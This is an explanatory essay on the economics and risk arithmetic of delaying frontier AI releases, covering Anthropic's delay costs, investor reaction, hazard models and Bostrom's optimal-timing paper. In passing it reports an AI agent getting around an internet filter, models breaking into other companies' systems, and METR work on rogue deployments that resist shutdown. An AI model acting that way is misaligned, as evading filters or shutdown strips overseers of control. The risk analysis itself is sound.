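The example's starting point is realistic for Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue works out at $67 billion a year. The end point is assumed but plausible. Revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, and another quarter at that rate would bring it to about $97 billion a year, so the example covers roughly one more quarter of growth. If revenue kept rising to $300 billion a year before levelling off, the same six-week delay would cost about $27 billion, because it would also postpone all the later growth.

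The $4 billion estimate is too high if old models keep selling well, because the formula assumes that none of the $35 billion rise happens until the delayed model arrives. A company can win new customers with the models it already has, and its existing customers can find more uses for them. Anthropic's growth while it held Mythos back is good evidence of this. The table shows how the loss shrinks if only part of the rise depends on the delayed model.

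| Length of delay | All of the rise depends on the new model | Half of it does | A quarter of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $1.3 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 6 weeks | $4.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 12 weeks | $8.1 billion | $4.0 billion | $2.0 billion |

The estimate is too low if customers leave for good, because the formula assumes that every sale is delayed and none is lost. If the delay permanently cost the company 5 percent of a $100 billion run rate, it would lose $5 billion every year, which is more than the entire original estimate. The customers who left might also have spent much more over time. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that customers who had spent $100 on Claude a year earlier were spending about $900 by September 2026, even after allowing for those who had cut back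 or stopped.

Customers seem willing to switch for at least some of their work. Vercel, a platform that gives software developers access to many companies' models, reported that open models handled more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money customers spent there. This suggests that customers move routine work to cheaper models within months but still pay for the best model for difficult work. If so, a short delay would do little lasting damage as long as the company's current model remained among the best, but considerably more if a rival overtook it.

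The formula can also underestimate the cost of delay for a model with a short commercial life. Suppose a model earns most of its money in the 26 weeks before a rival's better model replaces it, and the rival's launch date is fixed. A six-week delay then removes 23 percent of those 26 weeks. If quarterly revenue is $16.8 billion and models less than six months old bring in 80 percent of it, six weeks of their sales are worth about $6.2 billion. The actual loss would be smaller, because many customers would buy an older model from the same company while they waited.

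Falling prices add a little to the cost of delay. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data in which the price of processing text with AI fell by 97 percent between the end of 2024 and October 2026, from $17 to 50 cents. If that fall was steady, it was about 15 percent a month, and typical prices would drop by a fifth during a six-week delay. The best models probably lose value more slowly, since the average also reflects a shift towards cheap ones. Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20 percent in September, after OpenAI cut its own prices by 80 percent in July.

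With these adjustments, a six-week delay could plausibly cost a company of Anthropic's size between $1 billion and $6 billion, with a real possibility of much more if a rival takes the lead during the delay. This range is a rough judgement, since nobody has measured how much of Anthropic's growth depends on any one model.

A loss of $4 billion would be large compared with Anthropic's recent operating profit but small compared with the money it has on hand. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge that arose because the company's rising value increased the estimated value of what it owed to certain investors. The operating loss was $693 million, and in the second quarter Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million. A $4 billion loss would equal about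 four such quarters of profit, or about 3 percent of the $131 billion that, by Mowshowitz's count, the company had on hand even before it sold shares to the public.

### Chips and staff

Lost revenue matters more when a company cannot cut its costs to match. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55 percent of its revenue. Contracts fix much of this spending. Since late 2025 the company has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whether or not it has a new model to sell. During a delay, profit therefore falls by most of the lost revenue.

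Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that under one of these contracts, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. If the chips then stood idle for six weeks, Anthropic would pay about $4.3 billion for computing it didn't use, slightly more than the estimate of postponed revenue.

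Chips reserved for pretraining will almost certainly not stand idle during a delay, because a company can use them to serve customers, run safety tests or try out new methods on smaller models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic is continuing its research and development on a smaller scale during the delay. If customers want more of Claude than the company could otherwise supply, the freed chips could bring in revenue that covers part of the delay's cost.

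A six-week delay before training may also delay the release to customers by less than six weeks. If the SpaceXAI capacity arrives in December as planned, a run that starts in January can use more chips than one that started in November. For example, if pretraining would have taken 12 weeks on the chips available in November, and the company can use 25 percent more chips by January, pretraining would take 9.6 weeks, assuming speed rises in proportion. The company would then recover 2.4 of the six weeks. It could not recover time this way if it instead held back a finished model for six weeks.

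Staff time is a smaller expense. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Even if 150 people each cost the company $1 million a year, six weeks of their time would cost about $17 million. The main loss is the work they would otherwise have done on new models, but the company also benefits from the security work. UA.News reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, some of which might have led to expensive incidents later.

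### The lost lead

ABC News reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest American rival, a six-week delay would use up about half of its lead. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months. By that estimate, six weeks would be about a third of the gap.

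These fractions hold only if the rival keeps working at full speed. OpenAI had paused some of its own training in August and September and had shelved a release, so Anthropic may have lost less ground to it than the length of its delay suggests.

The harm from losing a lead is harder to estimate than the lead's length. The revenue estimate would already include most of the loss if new models only brought in customers, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve its own successors. He reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. A company that falls behind could then fall further behind each month, because its rival's model would also be better at AI research. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier supports this reading. At that pace, a company that loses six weeks gives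 up as much progress as it would have made in 12 weeks the year before.

No delay so far has shown whether a developer that waits can catch up when AI does much of the research. Anthropic held back the first Claude for about a year, lost the early consumer market, and was still at the frontier in 2026. But AI did far less of the research in 2022, so a company that waited a year now might not recover in the same way.

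### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks when Amodei announced the six-week delay. They rose 15.9 percent that day, from $91.88 to $106.45, which could be cited as evidence that investors reward caution.

But other things were pushing the price up. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was due to add Anthropic to one of them on 1 December. Funds that copy the index had to buy the shares around then, whatever they thought of the delay. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the shares were up more than 3 percent before the market opened on 30 November, after rising about 11 percent on the previous trading day.

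CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), a Chinese market report, lists three further causes. Several investment banks had just advised clients to buy, bargain hunters had been attracted when the shares fell below their original price of $83 a few days earlier, and Amodei's essay had eased some investors' worries about how carefully the company develops its models. The wider market also helped a little, with the Nasdaq Composite rising 1.45 percent that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

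Even without the index buying, one day's trading could not have revealed the cost of the delay. Scripps News put Anthropic's value at around $1.3 trillion. A loss of $4 billion is about 0.3 percent of that, and even the $27 billion loss in the high-growth example is only about 2 percent. The share price often moved by much more for other reasons. It rose from a low of $73.85 on 25 November to $121.04 on 3 December, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), a German article for investors. The rise on 30 November is decent evidence that investors did not see the delay as a disaster, but it is consistent with both a delay that cost nothing and one that cost several billion dollars.

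Investors would probably react more strongly if a delay visibly slowed growth. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) reports that after Anthropic shared some of its financial details in October, some investors cut their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week. AI shares were also falling then, so the company's figures explain only part of the cut. Still, the $500 billion cut is more than 100 times the estimated revenue loss from a six-week delay.

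Anthropic has some protection from such pressure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated public purpose. Its seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot force the company to release a model. But they can sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for chips.

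## How much risk must a delay remove to pay for itself?

If a six-week delay costs a company of Anthropic's size between $1 billion and $6 billion, its benefits must be worth at least that much to justify it. The main benefit is a lower chance of catastrophe, and its value is the reduction in that chance multiplied by the cost of the catastrophe. The calculation starts with how dangers add up over time.

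### Adding up hazards

Suppose that a period of danger carries a total hazard of 0.10. Divide the period into 100 short stretches, each with a hazard of 0.001. The chance of getting through one stretch safely is 0.999, and the chance of getting through all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5 percent. As the stretches get shorter, the chance of survival approaches e^(−0.10). For any total, or cumulative, hazard *H*, the probability of catastrophe is therefore

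*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*).

A cumulative hazard of 0.10 gives a probability of 9.5 percent.

Hazards are easier to work with than probabilities because they add. If one danger has a hazard of 0.1 and a second has a hazard of 0.05, the total is 0.15 and the probability is 13.9 percent. The hazard and the probability are almost equal for small dangers but differ a lot for large ones. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of catastrophe during a full-speed takeoff at 75 percent, which Gan converts to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Safety work that halved this hazard would cut the probability to 50 percent rather than halve it to 37.5 percent.

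### What a pause does to state and step hazard

State hazard grows with the time a model is in use, while step hazard grows with the number of advances to stronger models. Gan credits this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Suppose a company plans four more models, each advance carries a hazard of 0.01, and each month of using the newest model adds 0.002. If the company spends three months on each model, the four advances contribute 0.04 and the 12 months of use contribute 0.024, which gives a probability of 6.2 percent. If it spends six months on each, the advances still contribute 0.04, but the 24 months of use contribute 0.048, and the probability rises to 8.4 percent. Safety work during the extra year would have to cut the total hazard by 27 percent to bring the probability back to 6.2 percent.

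A six-month pause after the second model adds 0.012 of state hazard. The company still has to take the remaining two steps, so the pause only postpones their danger unless researchers use the time to make those steps safer.

A company that stops for good, rather than delaying, never takes those two steps and so avoids 0.02 of hazard. But people would still be using the second model, and at a hazard of 0.002 a month, the chance that it causes a catastrophe would reach 50 percent after about 29 years and keep rising. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) prove more generally that if the present state of technology carries any constant danger, staying in it forever makes a catastrophe certain.

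Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that faster technological progress usually improves humanity's long-term chances, because it shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage and makes societies richer and so more willing to pay for safety. In a revised version of their paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. The business newsletter 2PM takes this as a case against pauses in general, arguing in *Strategy* (2026) that when danger already exists, a pause only lengthens exposure to it.

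That goes further than Trammell and Aschenbrenner's original argument, whose main result is about speeding up all technology together. They accept that holding back a dangerous technology while protective ones advance may well reduce risk, and they say their paper is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies. Delaying one AI model is much closer to that targeted restraint than to halting growth.

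A short delay also seems to do little harm by their own numbers. In one example, the danger from technology is 0.1 percent a year and growing slowly, and jumping ahead ten years raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, falling six months behind would lower it by about 0.03 points. But the 0.1 percent is an assumption, and the danger could be much higher once powerful AI is in use.

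### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has finished a model, and releasing it today would carry a cumulative hazard of 0.10, covering everything that could go wrong because of the release. Each six months of safety work halves this deployment hazard. Waiting adds a hazard of 0.005 a month, perhaps because criminals are attacking with other AI systems and defenders don't yet have the new model.

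The waiting hazard should include only dangers that release would end or reduce. Thieves might steal the model's weights whether or not the company has released it, so the risk of theft cancels out of the comparison.

If the developer waits *t* months, the cumulative hazard is

*H*(*t*) = 0.10 × 2^(−*t*/6) + 0.005*t*.

| Wait | Deployment hazard | Hazard from waiting | Probability of catastrophe |
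|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 3 months | 0.071 | 0.015 | 8.2% |
| 6 months | 0.050 | 0.030 | 7.7% |
| 7 months | 0.045 | 0.035 | 7.6% |
| 9 months | 0.035 | 0.045 | 7.7% |
| 12 months | 0.025 | 0.060 | 8.1% |
| 18 months | 0.013 | 0.090 | 9.7% |

The best wait is about seven months, but any wait from six to nine months keeps the probability within 0.1 points of its lowest value. The risk is clearly rising by month 12, and waiting more than about 17 months is worse for the developer than releasing the model immediately.

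### When to stop waiting

In the table, the developer waits as long as the monthly fall in deployment hazard exceeds the hazard of waiting, which is 0.005. The deployment hazard falls by 0.0055 during the seventh month, so that month is worth waiting for. It falls by only 0.0049 during the eighth, so the developer should release the model at the end of the seventh month.

Calculus gives the exact date. If safety work reduces the deployment hazard *D* at a proportional rate *m* a month, and waiting has a hazard of *w* a month, the developer should wait as long as

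*m* × *D* > *w*.

Here *m* is ln 2 / 6, or about 0.116, and the two sides become equal after 7.2 months. Gan derives a more general rule in which *D* is all the remaining hazard, because what researchers learn during a pause can also make later models safer.

The rule can recommend releasing a model that is still dangerous. In the example, the deployment hazard at the best release date is 0.043, which alone means a 4.2 percent chance of catastrophe. Releasing the model then is the better choice only because further waiting would add more danger than safety work would remove, and because the example assumes that the developer will eventually release the model. A real developer could instead abandon it and build a safer one.

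Applying the rule month by month can also end a delay too early. Suppose testers need six months to build a new test suite, and the deployment hazard stays at 0.10 until they finish and then drops to 0.05. The hazard does not fall in the first month, so a developer following the rule would release immediately. Yet waiting the full six months would cut the probability of catastrophe from 9.5 to 7.7 percent, as in the table. When safety work lowers the hazard all at once, the developer has to compare the whole delay with no delay.

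### The firm's break-even point and society's

The example so far leaves out the financial cost of waiting. Suppose a six-month wait costs the firm 5 percent of its value, and a catastrophe would cost it all of its value. The wait lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1.8 percentage points, so it saves the firm an expected 1.8 percent of its value. That is much less than the wait costs, so the firm is better off releasing the model now. The delay would have to remove 5 percentage points of risk to pay for itself, and every wait in the example removes less than 2.

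The firm's loss stops at *V* because its shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. People outside the firm can lose far more than that in total. If their losses are *X*, the wait is worth it to society when

1.8% × (*V* + *X*) > 5% × *V*.

With unrounded figures, this holds once *X* exceeds about 1.7*V*. Economists call such outside losses externalities, meaning that they fall on people who have no part in the decision.

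The next table shows how much risk a six-month wait must remove at different levels of outside loss. It also gives the wait with the lowest expected total loss, assuming the firm's costs build up evenly over time.

| Losses outside the firm | Fall in probability needed for six months to pay | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 points | None |
| *V* | 2.5 points | 1.6 months |
| 10*V* | 0.45 points | 5.9 months |
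| 100*V* | 0.05 points | 7.1 months |

Large outside losses therefore justify a delay that removes very little risk. However large those losses become, though, the best delay in this example never exceeds 7.2 months, because waiting beyond that point makes the catastrophe more likely. When outside losses are at the break-even point of 1.7*V*, a six-month delay is as good as no delay, but a delay of just under three months would be better than either.

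The high rows of the table are realistic for a global catastrophe. Anthropic was worth around $1.3 trillion in late 2026, and the world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year. A disaster that destroyed one year's output would cost over 75 times the company's value.

It is less clear whether 5 percent is a realistic cost. If Anthropic's run rate would have risen from $65 billion to $100 billion, the formula for postponed revenue gives a loss of about $17.5 billion for a six-month delay. That is only 1.3 percent of the company's value, so a firm that saved 1.8 percent by waiting would wait out of self-interest. If the run rate would have risen to $300 billion, the loss is about $118 billion, or 9 percent, and the firm would release the model. The firm's choice depends just as much on how much risk the delay removes, and that figure is invented. If the delay removed 0.18 points instead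 of 1.8, the firm would release the model even if waiting cost only 1.3 percent.

Customers' losses from the delay also raise society's break-even point. If the delay cost customers as much as it cost the firm, outside losses from a catastrophe would have to exceed about 4.5*V* instead of 1.7*V*.

The externality remains when developers compete. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two developers, either of which could cause a catastrophe that ruins both. In the model, even a developer that fully counts its own ruin deploys earlier than is best for society, because it ignores the equal loss to the other. The Australian Treasury (2026) argues in a speech that governments, too, are likely to spend too little on preventing extinction, because much of the benefit goes to other countries and future generations.

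Money may also be a poor measure if the catastrophe is extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who weighs faster economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction. How much risk the planner accepts depends mainly on risk aversion, which in this model determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When risk aversion is above one, the planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much faster the economy would grow. At one or below, the planner accepts much more risk, and more still when growth is faster. So two people who agree on every probability in the example could still disagree about whether society should wait.

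### How fast safety research works

The example assumes that researchers halve the deployment hazard every six months. The table below shows how the best wait and the remaining probability of catastrophe change with that speed and with the waiting hazard.

| Deployment hazard halves every | Waiting hazard 0.001 a month | Waiting hazard 0.005 a month | Waiting hazard 0.010 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
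| 3 months | 13.6 months, 1.8% | 6.6 months, 5.3% | 3.6 months, 7.6% |
| 6 months | 21.2 months, 2.9% | 7.2 months, 7.6% | 1.2 months, 9.4% |
| 12 months | 30.4 months, 4.7% | 2.5 months, 9.4% | No wait, 9.5% |
| 24 months | 36.7 months, 6.9% | No wait, 9.5% | No wait, 9.5% |

At the original waiting hazard of 0.005, no delay is worthwhile if research takes longer than about 14 months to halve the risk of deployment. But when waiting is nearly safe, slower research calls for a longer delay, because each extra month still removes more risk than it adds.

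The waiting hazard therefore matters as much as the speed of research, and a developer can sometimes lower it. Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos while it delayed general release. If early access for defenders cut the waiting hazard from 0.005 to 0.001, the best delay before general release would rise from 7 to 21 months, and the risk would fall from 7.6 to 2.9 percent. The early users would add some risk, so the real gain would be smaller.

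Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgments to infer a reduction of 8.3 percent a month, which would halve the hazard about every eight months. At that rate, the best wait in the example is a little over six months and leaves a risk of 8.6 percent. The 8.3 percent figure is at least a reasoned estimate, but it rests on forecasters' opinions about what a safety regime would achieve.

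One reason to expect faster progress is Amodei's argument, cited by Gan, that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Anthropic has also found and fixed thousands of security issues, although that number does not show how much risk the fixes removed.

OpenAI's experience is less encouraging. It spent part of its two-week pause in August 2026 strengthening its research environments, but an agent still got around an internet filter in September. This suggests that two weeks were not enough to make the environments secure, though the August work may have prevented something worse. Extra chips may not help much either, because returns to safety research probably diminish. Gan assumes that a company using 20 times as much compute for safety would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

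### Internal use during the delay

In the example, the developer can postpone all the risk of deployment. But if employees keep using the model during the delay, some of that risk is already present.

Suppose that 0.04 of the 0.10 risk comes from internal use, which continues during the delay, and only 0.06 comes from release to customers. A six-month delay then halves the 0.06, removing 0.03, but waiting adds 0.03 of risk, so the company gains nothing. The best delay shrinks to just under three months and lowers the probability of catastrophe by only 0.2 percentage points.

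METR found in early 2026 that agents could not yet make a rogue deployment hard to shut down, which suggests that the risk of losing control of a model during internal use was still low. But METR expected that to change within months, so the assumption that most danger begins at release was already getting weaker.

The assumption holds up better for misuse by outsiders, who would have to steal an unreleased model to use it. A company can also restrict its own staff's use of a model, as Anthropic did with one frontier model while it improved its monitoring. This addresses more of the danger, but it also slows the company's research.

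### Accumulated chips

Chips keep accumulating during a pause in training, so a company can move through the next stages of capability faster once the pause ends. Critics of pauses call this build-up a compute overhang and worry that it would replace gradual progress with a sudden jump. The AI Futures Project warns that chips left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended.

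The compute a developer gains during a pause helps it recover lost time, but could also make the recovery more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a company that pauses for a year has four times as much when it resumes. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the company's research then runs about twice as fast as when it stopped.

Whether this raises the total risk depends on how step hazard responds to speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model step hazard per month as proportional to speed raised to a power ζ (zeta). At speed *v*, the time needed for a given stretch of progress is proportional to 1/*v*, so the step hazard for the whole stretch is proportional to *v*^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, because doubling it doubles the monthly hazard but halves the number of months. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the step hazard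 for the stretch. If ζ is below 1, moving faster lowers it.

When ζ equals 1, a pause can reduce risk even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company accumulates chips while it waits. Gan calculates this effect for a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but the extra chips then let the company spend less time at each of the later, more dangerous stages, which removes 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the probability instead, because by then the model in use is too dangerous to keep running for another year.

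There are good reasons to think ζ is above 1 for AI. When models arrive faster, testers have less time to examine each one, and mistakes in one model can carry over into its successor before anyone notices. But some protections can cover several developments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which guards against many risky biological experiments as easily as against one. A company's monitoring of its AI agents might work the same way, but every new model still needs its own tests. Nobody has estimated ζ for AI, so the size of the overhang problem is unknown.

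Bostrom's view of hardware progress gives the worry some support. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on his book, he thought fast hardware progress was undesirable largely because he judged the danger of waiting without advanced AI to be small compared with the danger of the transition to it. If he was right, there is little to gain from passing through the early stages quickly. But he was considering a world before advanced AI, whereas a pause now would leave capable models in use, some of which have already broken into other companies' systems.

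The company could also avoid a sudden jump by returning to its old pace. In Gan's scenario, a company that has paused for a year can follow its original development path with one-eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or customers. This is a strong answer to the overhang argument in principle, but the company would have to keep most of its new capacity out of capability research while its rivals used theirs. It may be unwilling to do that without a rule that binds everyone.

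Overhang is mainly a problem for pauses in training. If a company delays only the release, its training continues and its research chips don't stand idle, but unreleased models accumulate. After a year's delay, the public might receive two generations of improvement at once and have less chance to adapt to each.

### A less careful rival

A delay may also let another company release a similar model first. Suppose the rival has done less safety work and its release would carry a hazard of 0.15. If the rival deploys while the careful developer waits six months, the total hazard is as much as 0.18, counting the full six months of waiting, and the probability of catastrophe is 16.5 percent. If the rival does not deploy, the probability is 7.7 percent, as before.

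Waiting then reduces risk only if it raises the chance of the rival's release by less than about 21 percentage points. At that threshold, the risk of waiting, averaged over the two outcomes, equals the 9.5 percent risk of releasing at once. The increase counts only releases that the delay causes, so it excludes cases where the rival would have deployed its model anyway.

Six months is long enough for this to be a serious concern, as leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another. Tan's model also suggests that fear of catastrophe would not hold the rival back, because a developer that expects to suffer from a catastrophe no matter who causes it does not protect itself by waiting. But rivals do not always use a delay to pull ahead. OpenAI halted the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026, and Anthropic postponed its next training run about two months later.

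## How long should deployment wait if delay also costs lives?

When a developer holds back a model, the people it would have helped have to wait. If the model would have let researchers find a cancer drug a few months sooner, some patients will die who would otherwise have lived. This loss is probably small for today's models, but if an AI could cure most diseases, avoiding the loss might justify accepting even a large risk of catastrophe.

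In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if only the interests of people now alive count. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view.

### Surgery and the 97 percent

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, whereas some writers compare it to Russian roulette, which people can safely refuse to play. The heart patient may die during surgery but will eventually die of the disease without it. Waiting for a better surgeon might be sensible, though each month of waiting is also risky. Bostrom argues that a world without superintelligence is not safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day.

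His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure *x*, launching raises life expectancy when

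(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

That figure depends heavily on the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence raised life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would fall to 33 percent, or to 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

### Adding safety progress

The next model lets the developer wait. Until the launch, everyone has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year (1 in 40). Meanwhile, safety research cuts the risk of a failed launch by a fixed percentage each year. A later launch is safer, but fewer people live to see it. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is

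*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, *m*₀ is the present death rate of 0.025, and *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. *r* is the rate of safety progress, about 0.105 if research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year. If the formula gives a negative number, the best plan is to launch at once.

| Yearly cut in risk from safety research | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
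|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are worthwhile when research moves at a moderate pace. When research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile unless the risk is extreme. When it is very fast, most of the work is done within a year or two.

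This stopping rule is the same kind as in the earlier example of a developer with a finished model, except that most of the hazard of waiting now comes from ordinary death. The starting risk therefore affects how long the developer waits but not the risk at which it launches. The developer launches once the risk falls to about 19 percent if research cuts it by 10 percent a year, or to about 3 percent if research halves it each year.

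Bostrom then adds more realistic preferences. With a 20 percent risk and 10 percent yearly progress, the best wait in the basic model is eight months. If people value each later year of life 3 percent less than the one before, the best wait grows to 2.6 years, because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, it is best to launch immediately. Adding a moderate aversion to risk raises the best wait to 1.1 years.

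The assumed death rate may matter more than any of these changes. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year, a third of Bostrom's 2.5 percent. His figure gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive will die decades from now. Fewer people would therefore die during a short delay than the model assumes. A death rate of 0.8 percent would lower the formula's acceptable risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6, and lengthen the wait from eight months to roughly ten years. The correction is smaller in the versions where life improves after the launch, because delay also makes people wait for that better life.

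### A pause once the system exists

The models so far assume that safety research proceeds at a constant pace, but Bostrom expects it to speed up once the system exists. Before then, researchers can only study weaker predecessors and guess which methods will still work. Afterwards, they can run the real system in a closed environment, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to help with the research. He calls this sudden gain a "safety windfall" and expects progress to slow again as researchers solve the easier problems.

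In his main example, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists. The rate then drops to 25 percent for a year, 5 percent for the next five years, and 2 percent after that. The risk therefore falls by 30 percent in the first 3.6 months and by almost half in the first 1.3 years. At 5 percent a year, the same reduction would take more than 12 years.

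The table shows the best length of pause after the system exists, depending on how many years away the system is. Research before that point cuts the risk by 5 percent a year.

| System exists in | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
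| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Many of the pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because Bostrom assumes that progress slows at those points. Nobody has measured the rates of progress, so the table is better evidence for pausing while research is unusually productive than for any particular length of pause.

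If the developer can also choose how quickly to build the system, the best plan is often to build it fast and then pause before launch, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is five years away and the risk today is 20 percent. The best plan in the model is to build it immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years, which puts the launch 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have been ready.

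The weak point of this advice is that the models place all the risk of an AI catastrophe at launch, although an unreleased system can already be dangerous. Hurrying could also make the system riskier, because researchers would have less time to learn from earlier systems. Bostrom does consider a world that becomes more dangerous once such systems are close. If the yearly death rate doubles at that point, the best pause for a system that exists now and carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. But the danger from an unreleased system is also a reason to reach that stage more slowly.

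### What tests add

In the last model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, nobody knows how risky the system is. Its starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. The developer tests the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 20 percent risk fails a test 20 percent of the time. These weak tests usually expose a terrible system after a few attempts, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

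Safety testing makes people better off in all eight scenarios Bostrom tried. In one, testing lengthened the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and cut the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortened the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raised the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. People gained in the second case because the system could launch sooner if it kept passing. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

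### When only humanity's survival counts

Bostrom cites an earlier, simpler model, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities.) Binder aims to give humanity the best chance of surviving. Waiting makes deployment safer, but it leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that a superintelligent system could help prevent.

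If those other dangers have a yearly hazard of *b*, and safety work reduces the deployment risk at a rate *r*, the highest risk worth accepting is

*b* / (*b* + *r*).

With a background danger of 0.1 percent a year and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk from deployment is about 1 percent, or about 3 percent if the background danger is 0.3 percent a year. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could become a rational gamble.

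Selfish actors would accept more risk than humanity as a whole should. For example, nuclear war threatens a government's survival more than it threatens humanity's. If a government that cares about its own survival puts that danger at 1 percent a year, it would accept a deployment risk of up to about 9 percent. Sharing safety research could then backfire. Suppose a new technique cuts the deployment risk from 12 percent to 5 percent. The government would have waited at 12 percent, but now it deploys. The risk is still five times what humanity should accept. A developer afraid of losing to a rival might reason the same way.

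Bostrom's basic model uses almost the same formula, with the 2.5 percent death rate in place of *b*, which is why the acceptable risk is 19 percent in his model and 1 percent in Binder's. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether ordinary deaths are a reason to hurry. They are if the aim is to save people now alive, but not if it is only to keep humanity going, because new generations replace the people who die.

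### Objections to Bostrom's paper

Most critics object to counting only people now alive. One pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another said that living people also want their children to be happy and the world to continue, which a count of life-years leaves out.

In the discussion published with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is useful. He agreed that concern for children favours waiting, but noted that people also have parents who may not live through a long delay.

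This is a fair defence, but the results change a lot if people care even slightly about future generations. Suppose they would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. In the basic model, if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, launch could then wait almost 11 years instead of eight months. The risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of about 19 percent.

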